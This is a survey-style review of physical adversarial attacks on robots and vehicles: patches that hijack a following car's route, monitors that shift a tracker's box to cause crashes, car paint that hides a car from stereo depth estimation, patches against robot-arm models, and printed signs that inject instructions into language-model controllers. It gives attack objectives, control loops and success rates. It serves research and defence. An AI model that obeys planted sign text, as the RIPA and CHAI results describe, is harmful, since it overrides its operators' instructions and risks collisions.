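| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 80% |

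An ordinary black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding the person wasn't enough. Only drones that started about 2 metres away came within half a metre. Nobody has shown an attack drawing a commercial drone all the way from a normal following distance of 12 metres to a crash.

Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, and it wasn't one of the two designed for a shrinking box. Its pattern resembles a small standing person, which may be why it transferred. When tested on recorded frames with networks it wasn't computed for, it scored only 18 percent on average across a range of thresholds for box size and confidence, which would have made it seem nearly useless. Scores on single frames can evidently understate or exaggerate how dangerous an attack is.

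The researchers computed the patterns from footage taken within 20 metres, about the farthest that consumer drones usually follow a person. In phone footage, the patterns worked at that distance, and some still shrank the box at 30 or 40 metres. Angle limits the attack more than distance does. In digital tests, the attack still worked when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the drone, but it was much weaker at 30 degrees. A person who can see the drone can probably aim the umbrella to within 10 degrees.

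A robot carrying the pattern would have a harder task than the person with the umbrella, who is already inside the tracker's box, unless the drone was following that robot. These trackers search only a limited area around the previous box, so a pattern elsewhere in the picture would have no effect. To lure a drone away from a person, a second drone would have to fly between them and block the first drone's view of the person. It would also have to keep an umbrella-sized sheet aimed to within about 10 degrees while wind pushed against it.

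Hanfeld and colleagues' attacker didn't face the first of these problems, because its victim's network processed the whole image every time. Although the *FlyTrap* attack is harder, a robot using it might be able to back away as the victim approached and lead it somewhere, instead of waiting for it to arrive. The *FlyTrap* experiments didn't test this, since they used a person throughout.

### How few studies follow an error to the wheels

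Few studies test whether misread images change what a robot does. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, found that only 16 of 63 studies of attacks and defences tested how the vehicle behaved. About nine in ten tested a single component, such as the detector.

In their 2025 review, Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, of which researchers had tested only 4 on a system that combines several sensors. Combining sensors can affect whether a misread image changes what a robot does, since a car that misses an object with its camera may still find it with LiDAR. But the 4 aren't a count of studies that measured movement, because a robot with one camera can also drive in a closed loop.

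The reviewers drew a graph for each attack, from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to the vehicle's movement, to show where an error can stop spreading. An error passes each link only under certain conditions. In one example, an attacker uses a laser to create a false vehicle in a car's LiDAR data. Making it appear close enough to cause hard braking is difficult with current sensors. The attacker could instead place it farther away and make it move so that the prediction program forecasts a collision, but the movement would need to be consistent from frame to frame.

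The reviewers count an attack as highly continuous only if it works in at least 90 percent of frames. A tracker can make up for a lower rate, but errors in a planned path or a predicted movement usually need to last. Small details of the driving software can also stop an attack. For example, one attack places objects around a parked car so that the victim predicts the car will pull out. This worked on a simpler research system but would fail on Apollo, which doesn't predict the movement of nearly stationary objects.

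These graphs record expert judgement, not measurements. Fifteen specialists checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90 percent rated them correct or largely correct on each point. Only 53 percent were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty.

The review also leaves out end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path or driving commands. Such a network may have no separate tracker with a known rule for forgetting a sign, so there may be no R from which to calculate how long an attack must last. Researchers have to let the car drive to find out how a misread image affects it.

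## 2025 to 2026: a car that misleads the car behind it

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun and colleagues present an attack they call JackZebra. A lead car with a display on its back draws the car behind it off its route and to a place the attacker has chosen. The victim stays in its lane, stops at red lights and doesn't crash, but it takes the wrong turns, so a passenger who isn't following the route might not notice.

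The victim runs SimLingo, the driving program that stopped for the flower T-shirts. Its network turns the camera image and position, speed and navigation signals into waypoints. The attacker has the network's weights.

### Patches as steering commands

Before the attack, the program computes a small bank of patches. One of them makes the network plan to go straight, and the other four make it steer left or right by 6 or 18 degrees. To find each patch, the program solves

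min over d of [ max over b and c of L( y*, f(x', g + c) ) ]

where

x' = (1 - m) * (x + b) + m * d

The second line is the usual formula for pasting a patch d into a camera image x under a mask m, with an added term b for a small change to the pixels outside the patch. Similarly, c is a small change to g, which stands for signals such as GPS and navigation commands. The network is f, and y* is the series of waypoints for the turn the attacker wants. The loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to that series, so a probability of 0.25 means a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11.

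The inner maximum is the loss with the background and signals that weaken the patch most, within set limits. The outer minimum is the patch that does best under those conditions. In practice, the program picks a random driving scene and adjusts the patch's pixels to lower L. After every N such steps, it takes one step that changes b and c to raise L. One step doesn't find the worst case, so the method only approximates the formula.

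Athalye and colleagues' method averages over random conditions instead. A patch that works well on average can still fail badly in a few scenes, and one failure at a junction is enough to lose the victim. Training against bad conditions therefore suits a long attack better, at least in principle. The first version of the paper doesn't compare the two methods, and it uses only six camera frames to train each patch.

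### Watching the victim

During the attack, the lead car stays about 12 metres ahead and matches the victim's speed. It carries a GPS receiver and a rear-facing camera, and an object detector draws a box around the victim in the camera's image. The program uses the box to estimate the victim's position:

distance = f * W / w

angle = arctan( (u - u0) / f )

offset = a + distance * sin(angle)

Here f is the rear camera's focal length in pixels, W is the assumed width of the victim in metres, w is the width of the box in pixels, and u - u0 is how far the box is from the middle of the image. The lead car's own sideways distance from the attacker's route is a, so the offset is the victim's distance from that route. The program then calculates

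correction = -k1 * offset - k2 * (heading error)

and displays the patch with the closest steering angle. The heading error is the angle between the victim's direction and the route, and k1 and k2 are fixed numbers that set how strongly the program reacts.

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a car 1.8 metres wide fills 150 pixels. It is then 12 metres away. If the box is 100 pixels off centre, the angle is 5.7 degrees and the car is about 1.2 metres to one side. Let that be the right-hand side, with the lead car exactly on the route, and take 5 degrees per metre for k1 and 0.5 for k2 as an illustration. The correction is

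-5 * 1.2 - 0.5 * 5.7 = -8.9

or about 9 degrees to the left, so the program displays the patch for 6 degrees left. It changes patches only when the desired angle has changed by more than about 4 degrees, which keeps the display from flickering between two of them.

This makes route hijacking a control problem, like holding a car's speed on a hilly road. Cruise control measures the speed and adds throttle when the car slows down, so it doesn't need a map of the hills. Similarly, JackZebra measures the victim's position and adds steering when the victim drifts off the attacker's route. The victim keeps drifting because its navigation signals pull it towards its original route. Without feedback, even a steady error of 2 degrees would put the car 1.7 metres to the side after 50 metres, about half a lane.

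Feedback also means that each patch only has to push in the right direction with roughly the right strength. If a patch meant to produce 6 degrees of steering produces only 4, the victim turns too little, the offset grows and the program switches to a stronger patch. In one run, the victim's route turned left at a junction and the attacker's went straight. The attacker began with the "straight" patch. When the victim drifted slightly left, the attacker switched to a patch for about 6 degrees right, which brought the victim back.

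However, the program mistakes the victim's bearing, which is its direction from the rear camera, for its heading. A car that has begun to turn but is still directly behind has a bearing of zero, so the loop can't react until the car has moved sideways.

The attacking drone of 2023 also corrected for its victim's position, but it got that position from the laboratory's equipment. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, had already put a camera and a screen on a simulated roadside billboard. The camera estimated the position of an approaching car, and the screen showed an image computed to make the car steer at the angle the attacker wanted from that position. A sequence of images steered the car out of its lane and onto the wrong side of the road, which a single image had failed to do. A single image was enough, however, to make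 the car miss a right turn and go straight.

Patel and colleagues computed their images for one manoeuvre at one place. JackZebra's patches instead correspond to steering angles, so the attacker can combine them into any route that doesn't turn too sharply.

### Thirty-four of 39 routes

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA, the driving simulator used for the T-shirts. They took 13 ordinary routes and drew up three attacker's routes for each, with one, two or three junctions. At every junction, the attacker's route went a different way from the original. They counted a hijack as successful if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's destination inside ten minutes.

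| Junctions | Average length of route | Successful hijacks | Average share of route followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 m | 12 of 13 | 95% |
| 2 | 135 m | 12 of 13 | 94% |
| 3 | 175 m | 10 of 13 | 85% |

The paper also gives the average distance followed on three-junction routes as 174 metres, which would be about 99 percent of the average route, not the 85 percent in the last row. The count of successes doesn't depend on either figure.

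The researchers attribute the lower success rate on longer routes to the victim's growing pull towards its original route. Their list of failures doesn't support this very well. Two of the five failures were software crashes, and the other three involved turns sharper than 90 degrees, which the patches weren't strong enough to produce. A route with more junctions is more likely to include such a turn. With 13 routes in each group, the difference between 12 successes and 10 could also be chance.

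The paper calls the attack "long-horizon". At a steady 30 km/h, 175 metres takes 21 seconds, which is much longer than the moment in which most patch attacks have to work but only a small part of a taxi ride. These runs don't show whether the attack would hold for ten minutes.

The first version of the paper has no runs with a blank display, which would help show whether SimLingo simply follows the car in front, but its weather tests offer some evidence. The researchers repeated one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, and the victim followed the whole route in 11. Two of the failures came in heavy rain, which blurred both the patch and the lead car. The third came on a cloudy evening, when the low sun reflected off the back of the lead car as it turned. The victim's camera still had a clear view of the car, and only the patch's colours had changed. That run suggests that the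 patch was what made the victim follow, although it is just one run.

Traffic made no difference on the same route, even with 12 vehicles at each junction. The paper doesn't report whether any of them came between the two cars.

To measure how normal the hijacked driving was, the researchers compared it with SimLingo driving the same routes without being hijacked. The program recorded an average of 44 instances of hard braking per route for the hijacked car and 97 for the unhijacked one. It probably counted moments of hard braking, since the routes are too short for that many separate stops. The comparison suggests that following a steady lead car makes the ride smoother. The hijacked car ran none of the seven red lights, because the lead car stops for them and switches its display off until it can continue driving. The hijacked car failed at two of five stop signs because it stopped behind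 the lead car but didn't stop again at the line.

These figures all come from simulation. A later version of the paper adds real-world tests and reports a high success rate in those too. Sunlight on the display is likely to matter a great deal outdoors. One reflection defeated the simulated attack, and the sun badly weakened the attack that used Hoory and colleagues' screens.

### Navigation as an input and navigation as a check

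SimLingo's navigation signals go into the same network as the camera image, so a strong enough patch can outweigh them. Other driving programs use navigation to check the network's output. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested how much difference this makes. They computed fixed patches for the programs TCP, NEAT and Rails, and placed the patches in a simulated town. The attacker had each network's parameters but no access to the rest of the program.

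Patches meant to make the car stop worked on all three programs. The researchers also tested steering patches on TCP and NEAT, but these failed at first. On a straight road, for example, a patch made TCP's network plan a left turn into the oncoming lane, but the car drove straight on. Both programs compare the planned direction with the next GPS target on the route. If the two differ too much, the program discards the network's plan and steers towards the target.

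The researchers confirmed this with a test that did not depend on the patch. They replaced the network's planned direction with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rule, the patches pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT kept turning correctly even without its rule, probably because the patch had only weakened the planned turn and the steering controller compensated.

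A display that changes with the victim's response wouldn't get past such a rule, because a stronger patch only moves the plan farther from the GPS target. The attacker might do better with small deviations that stay within the rule's limit, or at places where the rule allows larger ones. According to Wong and colleagues, TCP's GPS rules alone make a steering attack impossible at 30 percent or more of the locations in the town. An attack could still work at some of the others, but a hijacker needs to succeed at every junction on the route.

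The missed turn is the clearest sign of the attack. JackZebra doesn't interfere with the victim's GPS, so the car's position remains correct and soon shows that it has left the planned route. Ordinary navigation software responds by computing a new route to the same destination, so the attacker has to divert the car again at the next junction. The software could also count the missed turns. A closed road might explain one, but three in a row behind the same car would justify stopping or calling for help.

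For the same reason, a victim car that reaches the attacker's destination would probably set off again once the road was clear. Its navigation still holds the original destination, and it presumably stopped because the lead car had stopped in front of it.

A high-definition map would make the attack even harder. A car that plans with such a map takes its lanes and turns from the map and uses the camera mainly to detect other road users and signals. A patch designed to shift a network's waypoints has no obvious way to change that plan, although it might make the car brake. A remote operator, such as those robotaxi services employ, could also notice a car leaving its route. JackZebra is therefore mostly a threat to cars that steer from camera images through one network and have nobody watching. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) cites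 surveys that list more than 20 designs for driving with vision-language models, the family that includes SimLingo. An attack's success against one of these designs is weak evidence that it would work against the others.

### Staying 12 metres ahead

The lead car must also hold its position ahead of the victim. At 50 km/h, a car covers a 12-metre gap in less than 0.9 seconds, while many drivers learn to leave two seconds, or about 28 metres. The attacker can't make the victim follow more closely than the victim's software allows.

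The gap determines how large the patch appears. SimLingo's camera in these tests had an image 1,920 pixels wide and a field of view of 110 degrees, which works out to a focal length of about 670 pixels. A display 1.5 metres wide, to take a plausible size for the back of a car, spans

670 * 1.5 / 12 = 84 pixels

at 12 metres and only 36 pixels at 28 metres. Even at the shorter distance, a square display of that width covers less than half a percent of the image. It is striking that so small a patch can steer a car, but an attacker has little to spare if the victim drops back.

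The attacker must first get in front of the victim, and the attack breaks if another vehicle cuts in between them or the victim overtakes. The lead car must also drive the whole route. At one junction with a 135-degree turn, it couldn't complete the turn while keeping its position relative to the victim, and both cars stopped.

### Causing a crash with a few frames

An attacker who wants a collision needs much less time in front. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ControlLoc*, put a monitor on the back of a car and used it to change where the following car's software places the lead car. They attacked a conventional system with a separate detector and tracker. The attacker has the detector's parameters and knows how much a new bounding box must overlap an existing track for the tracker to match them.

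For a few frames, the patch removes the detector's box around the lead car and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The false box is as far from the original as possible while still overlapping it enough for the tracker to match it to the car. A box shifted by half the car's width has an IoU of 0.33 with the original, which would pass a threshold of 0.3. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that is a shift of 90 centimetres between two frames. At 20 frames a second, a tracker that treated the shift as real motion would estimate a sideways speed of 18 metres per second.

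The monitor can then show an ordinary advertisement again. The detector finds the lead car in its true position, but the track has moved too far away to match it. The error is prolonged by the same tracking rules that protected Wang and colleagues' simulated car from brief missed detections at the stop sign.

If the false movement makes the lead car seem to leave the lane, the victim may drive into that car. If it makes a car in the next lane seem to move into the victim's path, the victim may brake unnecessarily.

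On recorded driving data, the attack succeeded in 98 percent of cases and needed about three frames on average. Ma and colleagues then filmed a real car with the monitor on its back, outdoors and from several angles. The attack succeeded in 79 percent of these tests, while an earlier method for the same purpose never worked. Both sets of tests covered only the detector and tracker. The effect on driving was tested in a simulator with Apollo, where the victim hit the lead car in 72.5 percent of runs of the first kind and made an unnecessary emergency stop in 96.3 percent of the second.

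### A painted car that blends into the road

A lead car whose paint alone can hide it doesn't need a screen, a camera or any knowledge of the car behind. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern that covers a car's whole surface and misleads stereo cameras. Zhou and colleagues had misled such cameras with two lights. Paint can change which points the network matches between the left and right images, and so the distance it calculates, even though it can't change where a point on the car appears in either image.

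Earlier attacks on distance estimates tried to push the car infinitely far away. This leaves a car-shaped hole in the depth map, the image in which each pixel stands for a distance. Zhao and colleagues instead tried to give the car the same depth as its surroundings. The surroundings differ from top to bottom, because the road beside the wheels is close and whatever shows past the roof is far away. Their program therefore treats the two parts separately and reduces

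(A_top - B_top)^2 + (A_bottom - B_bottom)^2 + 5 * NPS + 0.1 * TV

A is the average depth the network predicts for that part of the car, and B is the average depth of the background around it. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and TV is the usual smoothness term.

The program also has to draw the car correctly from both camera positions. When the researchers used the left camera's view of the car for both images, 67 percent of the car's pixels still stood out from the background in depth. With the correct geometry, only 6 percent did.

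The driving test again used CARLA and Apollo. With the painted car ahead, the victim crashed in 62 to 76 percent of runs, depending on which of five stereo networks it used. It never crashed into a car with ordinary paint or a random pattern, and two earlier patch designs caused crashes in 4 to 17 percent of runs. In the researchers' examples, the victim normally slowed down and changed lanes, but with the painted car ahead it kept its speed and lane and hit the car from behind.

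Each pattern was mostly paired with a specific network, but the patterns transferred fairly well to others. A pattern computed for a network called PSMNet left 9 percent of the car's pixels standing out on a similar network and 13 percent on a less similar one.

A LiDAR would still receive echoes from the painted car, so the threat is greatest for cars that rely on cameras to measure distance. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) concerns patches on the back of a lead car that disturb a single camera's estimate of that car's distance. According to the study, only some of these patches cause errors that lead to unsafe driving. To test safety measures, the researchers inserted wrong distances directly instead of using patches.

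For their physical test, Zhao and colleagues used two phones to photograph a 3D-printed model car at 1:30 scale. In 300 pairs of photographs, 7 to 10 percent of the painted model's pixels stood out from the background, compared with 40 to 56 percent for a plain one. This is good evidence that the printed colours still work when photographed with a real camera in real light. It is weaker evidence about distance, because in a faithful model the gap between the cameras has to shrink by the same factor as everything else. A half-metre gap on a real car becomes less than 2 centimetres, which is hard to arrange with two phones. The researchers did not test the pattern on a full-size car or with a real car approaching from behind.

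## 2025 to 2026: patches and written signs against general-purpose robots

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are closely related to SimLingo. A VLA turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. One VLA can handle many tasks because only the instruction changes.

Most of the attacks on these robots did not involve a second robot. Researchers pasted a pattern into the victim's camera images, added it to a simulated scene or set up a printed copy by hand. In one exception, a robot car carried a printed sign that the model driving another car treated as an instruction.

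### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, describe how OpenVLA, a widely used open model, works:

1. A vision encoder turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the picture.
2. A projector converts the features into the form in which a language model receives words.
3. The language model processes the image and the instruction together.
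4. An action head turns the result into a command, typically seven numbers that move the hand, rotate it, and open or close the gripper.

The robot carries out the command, takes a new image and repeats the process.

Another widely used model, π0, produces a series of commands at once. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in ten steps:

new A = A + v(A, o) / 10

A is the series of commands so far, and o is the robot's input (camera images, instruction and joint positions). The network outputs v, the direction from the random numbers to the right commands. If one number starts at -0.6 and should end at 0.4, the ideal v is 1 and each step adds 0.1.

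A patch changes o, so it can disturb every step. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) computed a patch that changes v as much as possible at the first step. They pasted it over the gripper in images from a simulated arm's wrist camera, covering about 2 percent of each image. The arm then failed 99.8 percent of the tasks it could otherwise do, while a random patch of the same size made it fail less than 4 percent. In five runs that the researchers examined closely, the gripper closed almost at once and the arm moved without getting near the object.

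Patches computed to disturb the first three or first five steps did worse, at about 78 and 80 percent respectively. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicts between steps, since the pixel changes that disturb one step can work against those that disturb another. This can only partly explain the result, because they found that the first step conflicts with the last steps but agrees well with its neighbours.

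### Computing a patch on one model and using it on another

Most attacks in the earlier sections required a copy of the victim's network. Such a copy is easier to get for VLAs, because many developers download a model such as OpenVLA or π0 and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own robot and tasks. An attacker can download the same model, and a patch that still works after fine-tuning could threaten every robot built on that model.

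Lu and colleagues tested this by computing patches on OpenVLA and using them against OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Other researchers had fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT from OpenVLA with a different method, while π0 has a different design and training data.

Their program mainly pushes the vision encoder's features away from their normal values. The researchers expected the attack to transfer to the victim model because a linear formula could predict about 65 percent of the variation in that model's features from those of the attacker's model.

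The tests ran in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of tabletop tasks. The patch covered 5 percent of the image, and each figure in the table comes from 400 runs.

| Victim | Tasks completed without a patch | With a patch computed on simulated images | With a patch computed on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four groups | 98% | 6% | 40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each group | 97% | 44% | 62% |
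| π0 | 92% | 86% | 84% |

The attacker had an advantage in the column where success fell from 98 to 6 percent, because the researchers computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on LIBERO's longest tasks. Against the separate models, the same patch cut success to 3 percent on those tasks but only to between 43 and 66 percent on the other groups. For the last column, they used the general version of OpenVLA and images of real robots, which is closer to what an outsider with only the public model could do. The patch still greatly reduced success.

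The patches hardly transferred to π0, lowering its success rate by only 6 to 8 percentage points. A drop that small may not require a computed pattern, since a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 points.

Tae and Lee also found weak transfer, although they used two versions of the same model. A patch computed on π0 made its successor, π0.5, fail 0.4 percent of the tasks it could otherwise do, and a patch twice as wide made it fail 9 percent. A patch computed on π0.5 made π0 fail 25 percent. They concluded that an effective attack needs access to the exact model on the robot.

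### A patch under the object

That conclusion may be too strong. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer with a patch 25 centimetres square on the simulated table, beneath the object the robot had to pick up. They computed the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. They tested it on FastWAM and four other models, with 400 runs for each figure.

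| Model | No patch | Random patch under the object | Computed patch under the object | Computed patch in the middle of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 35% | 78% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 42% | 80% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 41% | 77% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% | 75% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% | 50% |

The patch worked on all four models it wasn't computed for and did the most damage to π0, which had resisted Lu and colleagues' patches. The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. Against FastWAM, a random patch under the object did more harm than the computed patch in the middle of the table.

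Liu and colleagues also recomputed the two earlier attacks on FastWAM, using the same patch size and position as in their own attack. The DRIFT version cut π0's success rate to 35 percent and the version based on *When Robots Obey the Patch* cut it to 49 percent, so both transferred far better than in their original papers. The attacker's model had changed too, but the larger patch and its new position probably explain much of the improvement. Lu and colleagues had already found that a larger patch does more damage. OpenVLA-OFT completed 80 percent of its tasks when the patch covered 3 percent of the image, but only 21 percent when it covered 10 percent.

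An attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the same patch under the second object instead of the first. The robot failed in 290 of 300 runs, and in 253 of those it had already handled the first object correctly. All six tasks came from the group the researchers had used to compute the patch, and they didn't try a random patch under the second object, so it isn't clear how much of this effect came from the patch's pattern.

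### Printed patches and real arms

The tests above cover thousands of simulated runs, but tests on real robots are much smaller. Lu and colleagues tried a printed patch on three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. A robot that succeeds in about a quarter of its attempts despite the patch could still fail all nine. They also report that the patch worked wherever they put it, but they base this on three trials, and Liu and colleagues found in a far larger simulated test that position matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues also report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot.

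*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* reports the best count, from tests on an arm running OpenVLA under a fixed overhead camera. The researchers mounted a printed patch 18 centimetres square on a stand, facing the camera. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

| Task | Completed without the patch | Completed with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
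| Move a toy tiger between two bowls | 58% | 8% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers didn't test a sheet with an ordinary picture, so some of the effect could be simple distraction.

The method needs only the first frames of a run. It finds the part of the image to which the model gives the most weight and places the patch there. It then adjusts the patch's pixels to shift the model's focus away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path. In simulation, 81 percent of runs failed when the method had 30 frames to work with, and 59 percent when it had 10.

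The attack therefore transfers from the beginning of a run to the rest of it, but not from one model to another, because the program requires the victim model's internal values. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a real robot would keep moving, so an attacker might have to use the patch the next time the robot repeats the task.

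### Cameras that move with the arm

A flat patch appears narrower in one direction as a wrist camera moves away from a straight-on view. Its apparent width is proportional to the cosine of the camera's angle from straight-on, so it falls to half the full width at 60 degrees and about a sixth at 80 degrees.

*Beyond the Patch* compares a flat patch with a pattern wrapped around a bottle. The attack targeted a small network trained to reach for a soup can, not a VLA. The pattern was meant to make the simulated gripper go to the attacker's object instead.

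| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Patterned bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 73% | 78% |
| 40 to 50 degrees | 31% | 60% |
| 70 to 90 degrees | 11% | 34% |
| Average over all angles | 40% | 58% |

Part of a solid object's surface always faces the camera, so the pattern loses less of its effect. It still lost more than half at the steepest angles.

The distance also changes as the camera approaches the object, so the program first computes a coarse pattern for distant views and then adds fine detail for close ones. Patterns made in this order diverted the gripper to the attacker's object in 80 percent of runs, compared with 74 percent when the program mixed all distances and 67 percent when it started with close views.

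The choice of target made a much larger difference. When the researchers computed a pattern only to disturb the arm, without drawing it towards the object, just 15 percent of runs failed. The disturbed arm soon turned its camera away from the object and recovered, whereas a pattern that attracts the arm stays in the camera's view.

The researchers then tested a patterned cube and cylinder on a real Fetch robot, with 30 trials for each object in each of two settings. The gripper went to the attacker's object in 60 and 73 percent of trials in the first setting, and in 50 and 53 percent in the second. When someone moved the object during the task, the figures fell to 47 percent in the first setting and 40 percent in the second.

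### What a carrier would have to do

Those trials with a moved object are the closest this work on patterns comes to testing a mobile carrier. They suggest that a robot could bring such an object into an arm's view and still divert the arm fairly often. A carrier might also help a pattern that only disturbs the arm, by following the wrist camera to keep the pattern in view. But the carrier would have to work within the arm's reach, and an attack that attracts the gripper risks a collision with the carrier.

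Weight is unlikely to be a problem for the flat patches, since even Liu and colleagues' would weigh only 5 grams on ordinary office paper. Putting them in the right place is harder:

- The DRIFT patch stays at one spot in the wrist camera's image, so another robot would have to stick it to the gripper or copy the gripper's every movement.
- Liu and colleagues' patch lies under the object, so a carrier would have to lift the object first or deliver it on a printed mat.
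- The patch on the stand only needs to face a fixed camera from a suitable place. A wheeled robot or a drone could probably do the stand's job if it could get into the workspace.

### Signs that a robot reads as instructions

A sign with readable words is easier to carry than a patch because it doesn't depend on exact pixels. It works on robots whose software can read text but doesn't separate the owner's instructions from other words in view.

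*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot that reads labels with text-recognition software and passes the words to a language model, which picks an action. The labels contained an order to go to one zone, followed by an added order to go to another. Dorzhiev tried three forms of the added order on five models, with 100 runs for each combination.

Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n-E4B followed the added order every time. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B never followed a plain order to ignore the earlier instructions, but always followed one formatted to imitate a trusted message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed one of the imitations in 61 percent of runs. Size evidently doesn't protect a model. The counts are less informative than they seem because Dorzhiev turned off the models' deliberate randomness, so 100 runs with the same words are close to one run repeated 100 times.

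*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that read signs directly from camera images. An attacking language model suggests short phrases, and a program pastes each one into several images and checks the target model's answers. The attacking model uses the results to suggest better phrases. A second search then chooses the best phrase and its colours without access to the target model's internal values.

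The phrase and its colours both matter. In a test where a drone had to pick a roof to land on, the full method made GPT-4o give the attacker's answer in 73 percent of images. The rate was 26 percent for good phrases in plain colours and 6 percent for a poor phrase in optimised colours.

The table shows the share of images for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search.

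| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Real robot car, sign on another robot car | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

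InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the signs affected it much less than the last column suggests. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If so, improving a model's reading could make it more vulnerable to this attack.

In the fourth row, a second robot car stood in front of the victim as an obstacle, carrying a sign with a printed instruction to proceed. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still chose to proceed and gave the sign as its reason. The comparison photographs had no sign, so they don't show whether a sign with harmless words would also have changed some answers.

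This carrier had a much easier job than Hanfeld and colleagues' drone because it only had to stand where the victim's camera could read the sign. The attack worked across different positions and lighting. People can read the sign too, although signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the researchers' examples.

The figures for the real car count wrong answers to photographs, not collisions. Burbano and colleagues did test the effect on movement in a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the unsafe roof in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

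In both *RIPA* and *CHAI*, a model gave its decision in words and other software turned that into movement. A safety check between those steps could compare the decision with data from the robot's other sensors. A VLA produces the movement directly. Neither study attacked one, so they don't show whether a written sign could redirect it.

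## 2020 to 2026: what one deceived robot does to its team

Robots in a team act on each other's data and movements, so an error in one can affect others that the attacker never came near. A deceived robot may send its teammates a wrong position for itself or a wrong detection, such as a car that isn't there. Even if it sends nothing, it may move to the wrong place, and its neighbours then move to keep their distance from it.

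### Two drones and a landmark

In *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025) studied position sharing between two real drones. Each drone used its camera to find a wheeled robot serving as a landmark, worked out its own position relative to that robot and shared the result over a wireless network. The drones were supposed to fly back and forth side by side, 90 centimetres apart.

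Only the second drone was under attack. The researchers generated errors in the detector's output by hand rather than placing an adversarial pattern in the scene. They argued that very different attacks have the same few effects: the detector mislabels the object, puts the box in the wrong place, or produces so many boxes that the software slows down.

The drones estimated distance from the width of the landmark's box, so a box 25 percent too wide makes the landmark seem 20 percent too close. The formation rule then passes such an error on to the other drone. Leaving out the planned back-and-forth movement, each drone follows

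acceleration = -0.73 * (own offset - other drone's offset) - 1.09 * (speed error)

where an offset is a drone's distance from its assigned place. Suppose both drones are in place, but a false measurement puts the second one 40 centimetres too far right. The second drone moves left and the first moves right until the two reported offsets match. Each has then moved 20 centimetres. The first drone is out of place even though its own camera is working perfectly.

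### Lost measurements in a Kalman filter

Each drone combined its measurements in a Kalman filter, a standard method that keeps an estimate of position and velocity, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The filter ran about 28 times a second. It first predicted the new position from the old position and velocity, then corrected the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + a * K1 * (measured position - predicted position) + K2 * (measured velocity - predicted velocity)

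The number a is 1 if the camera supplies a position and 0 if it doesn't. The gains K1 and K2 set how far each measurement moves the estimate. For position in one direction,

K1 = P / (P + R)

where P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is that of the measurement, both as variances. The researchers calculated R from the detector's confidence, as 0.4 * (1 - confidence) + 0.01. At a confidence of 0.9, R is 0.05. If P is also 0.05, the gain is a half, so a prediction of 2.0 metres and a measurement of 2.2 metres give an estimate of 2.1 metres, ignoring the velocity term.

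If the detector labels the landmark "airplane", a is 0 and the estimate stays at 2.0 metres. The drone can continue for a while on its velocity measurements, but their errors add up, and P grows by about 0.05 with every missed frame.

### The gate against false measurements

A detector under attack may also produce several boxes, each implying a different position. The filter accepts a position only if it passes a gate, which in one direction is

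(measured position - predicted position)^2 / (P + R) <= 2.45^2

It then uses the accepted position closest to the prediction. With P and R both at 0.05, the gate rejects any position more than 77 centimetres from the prediction.

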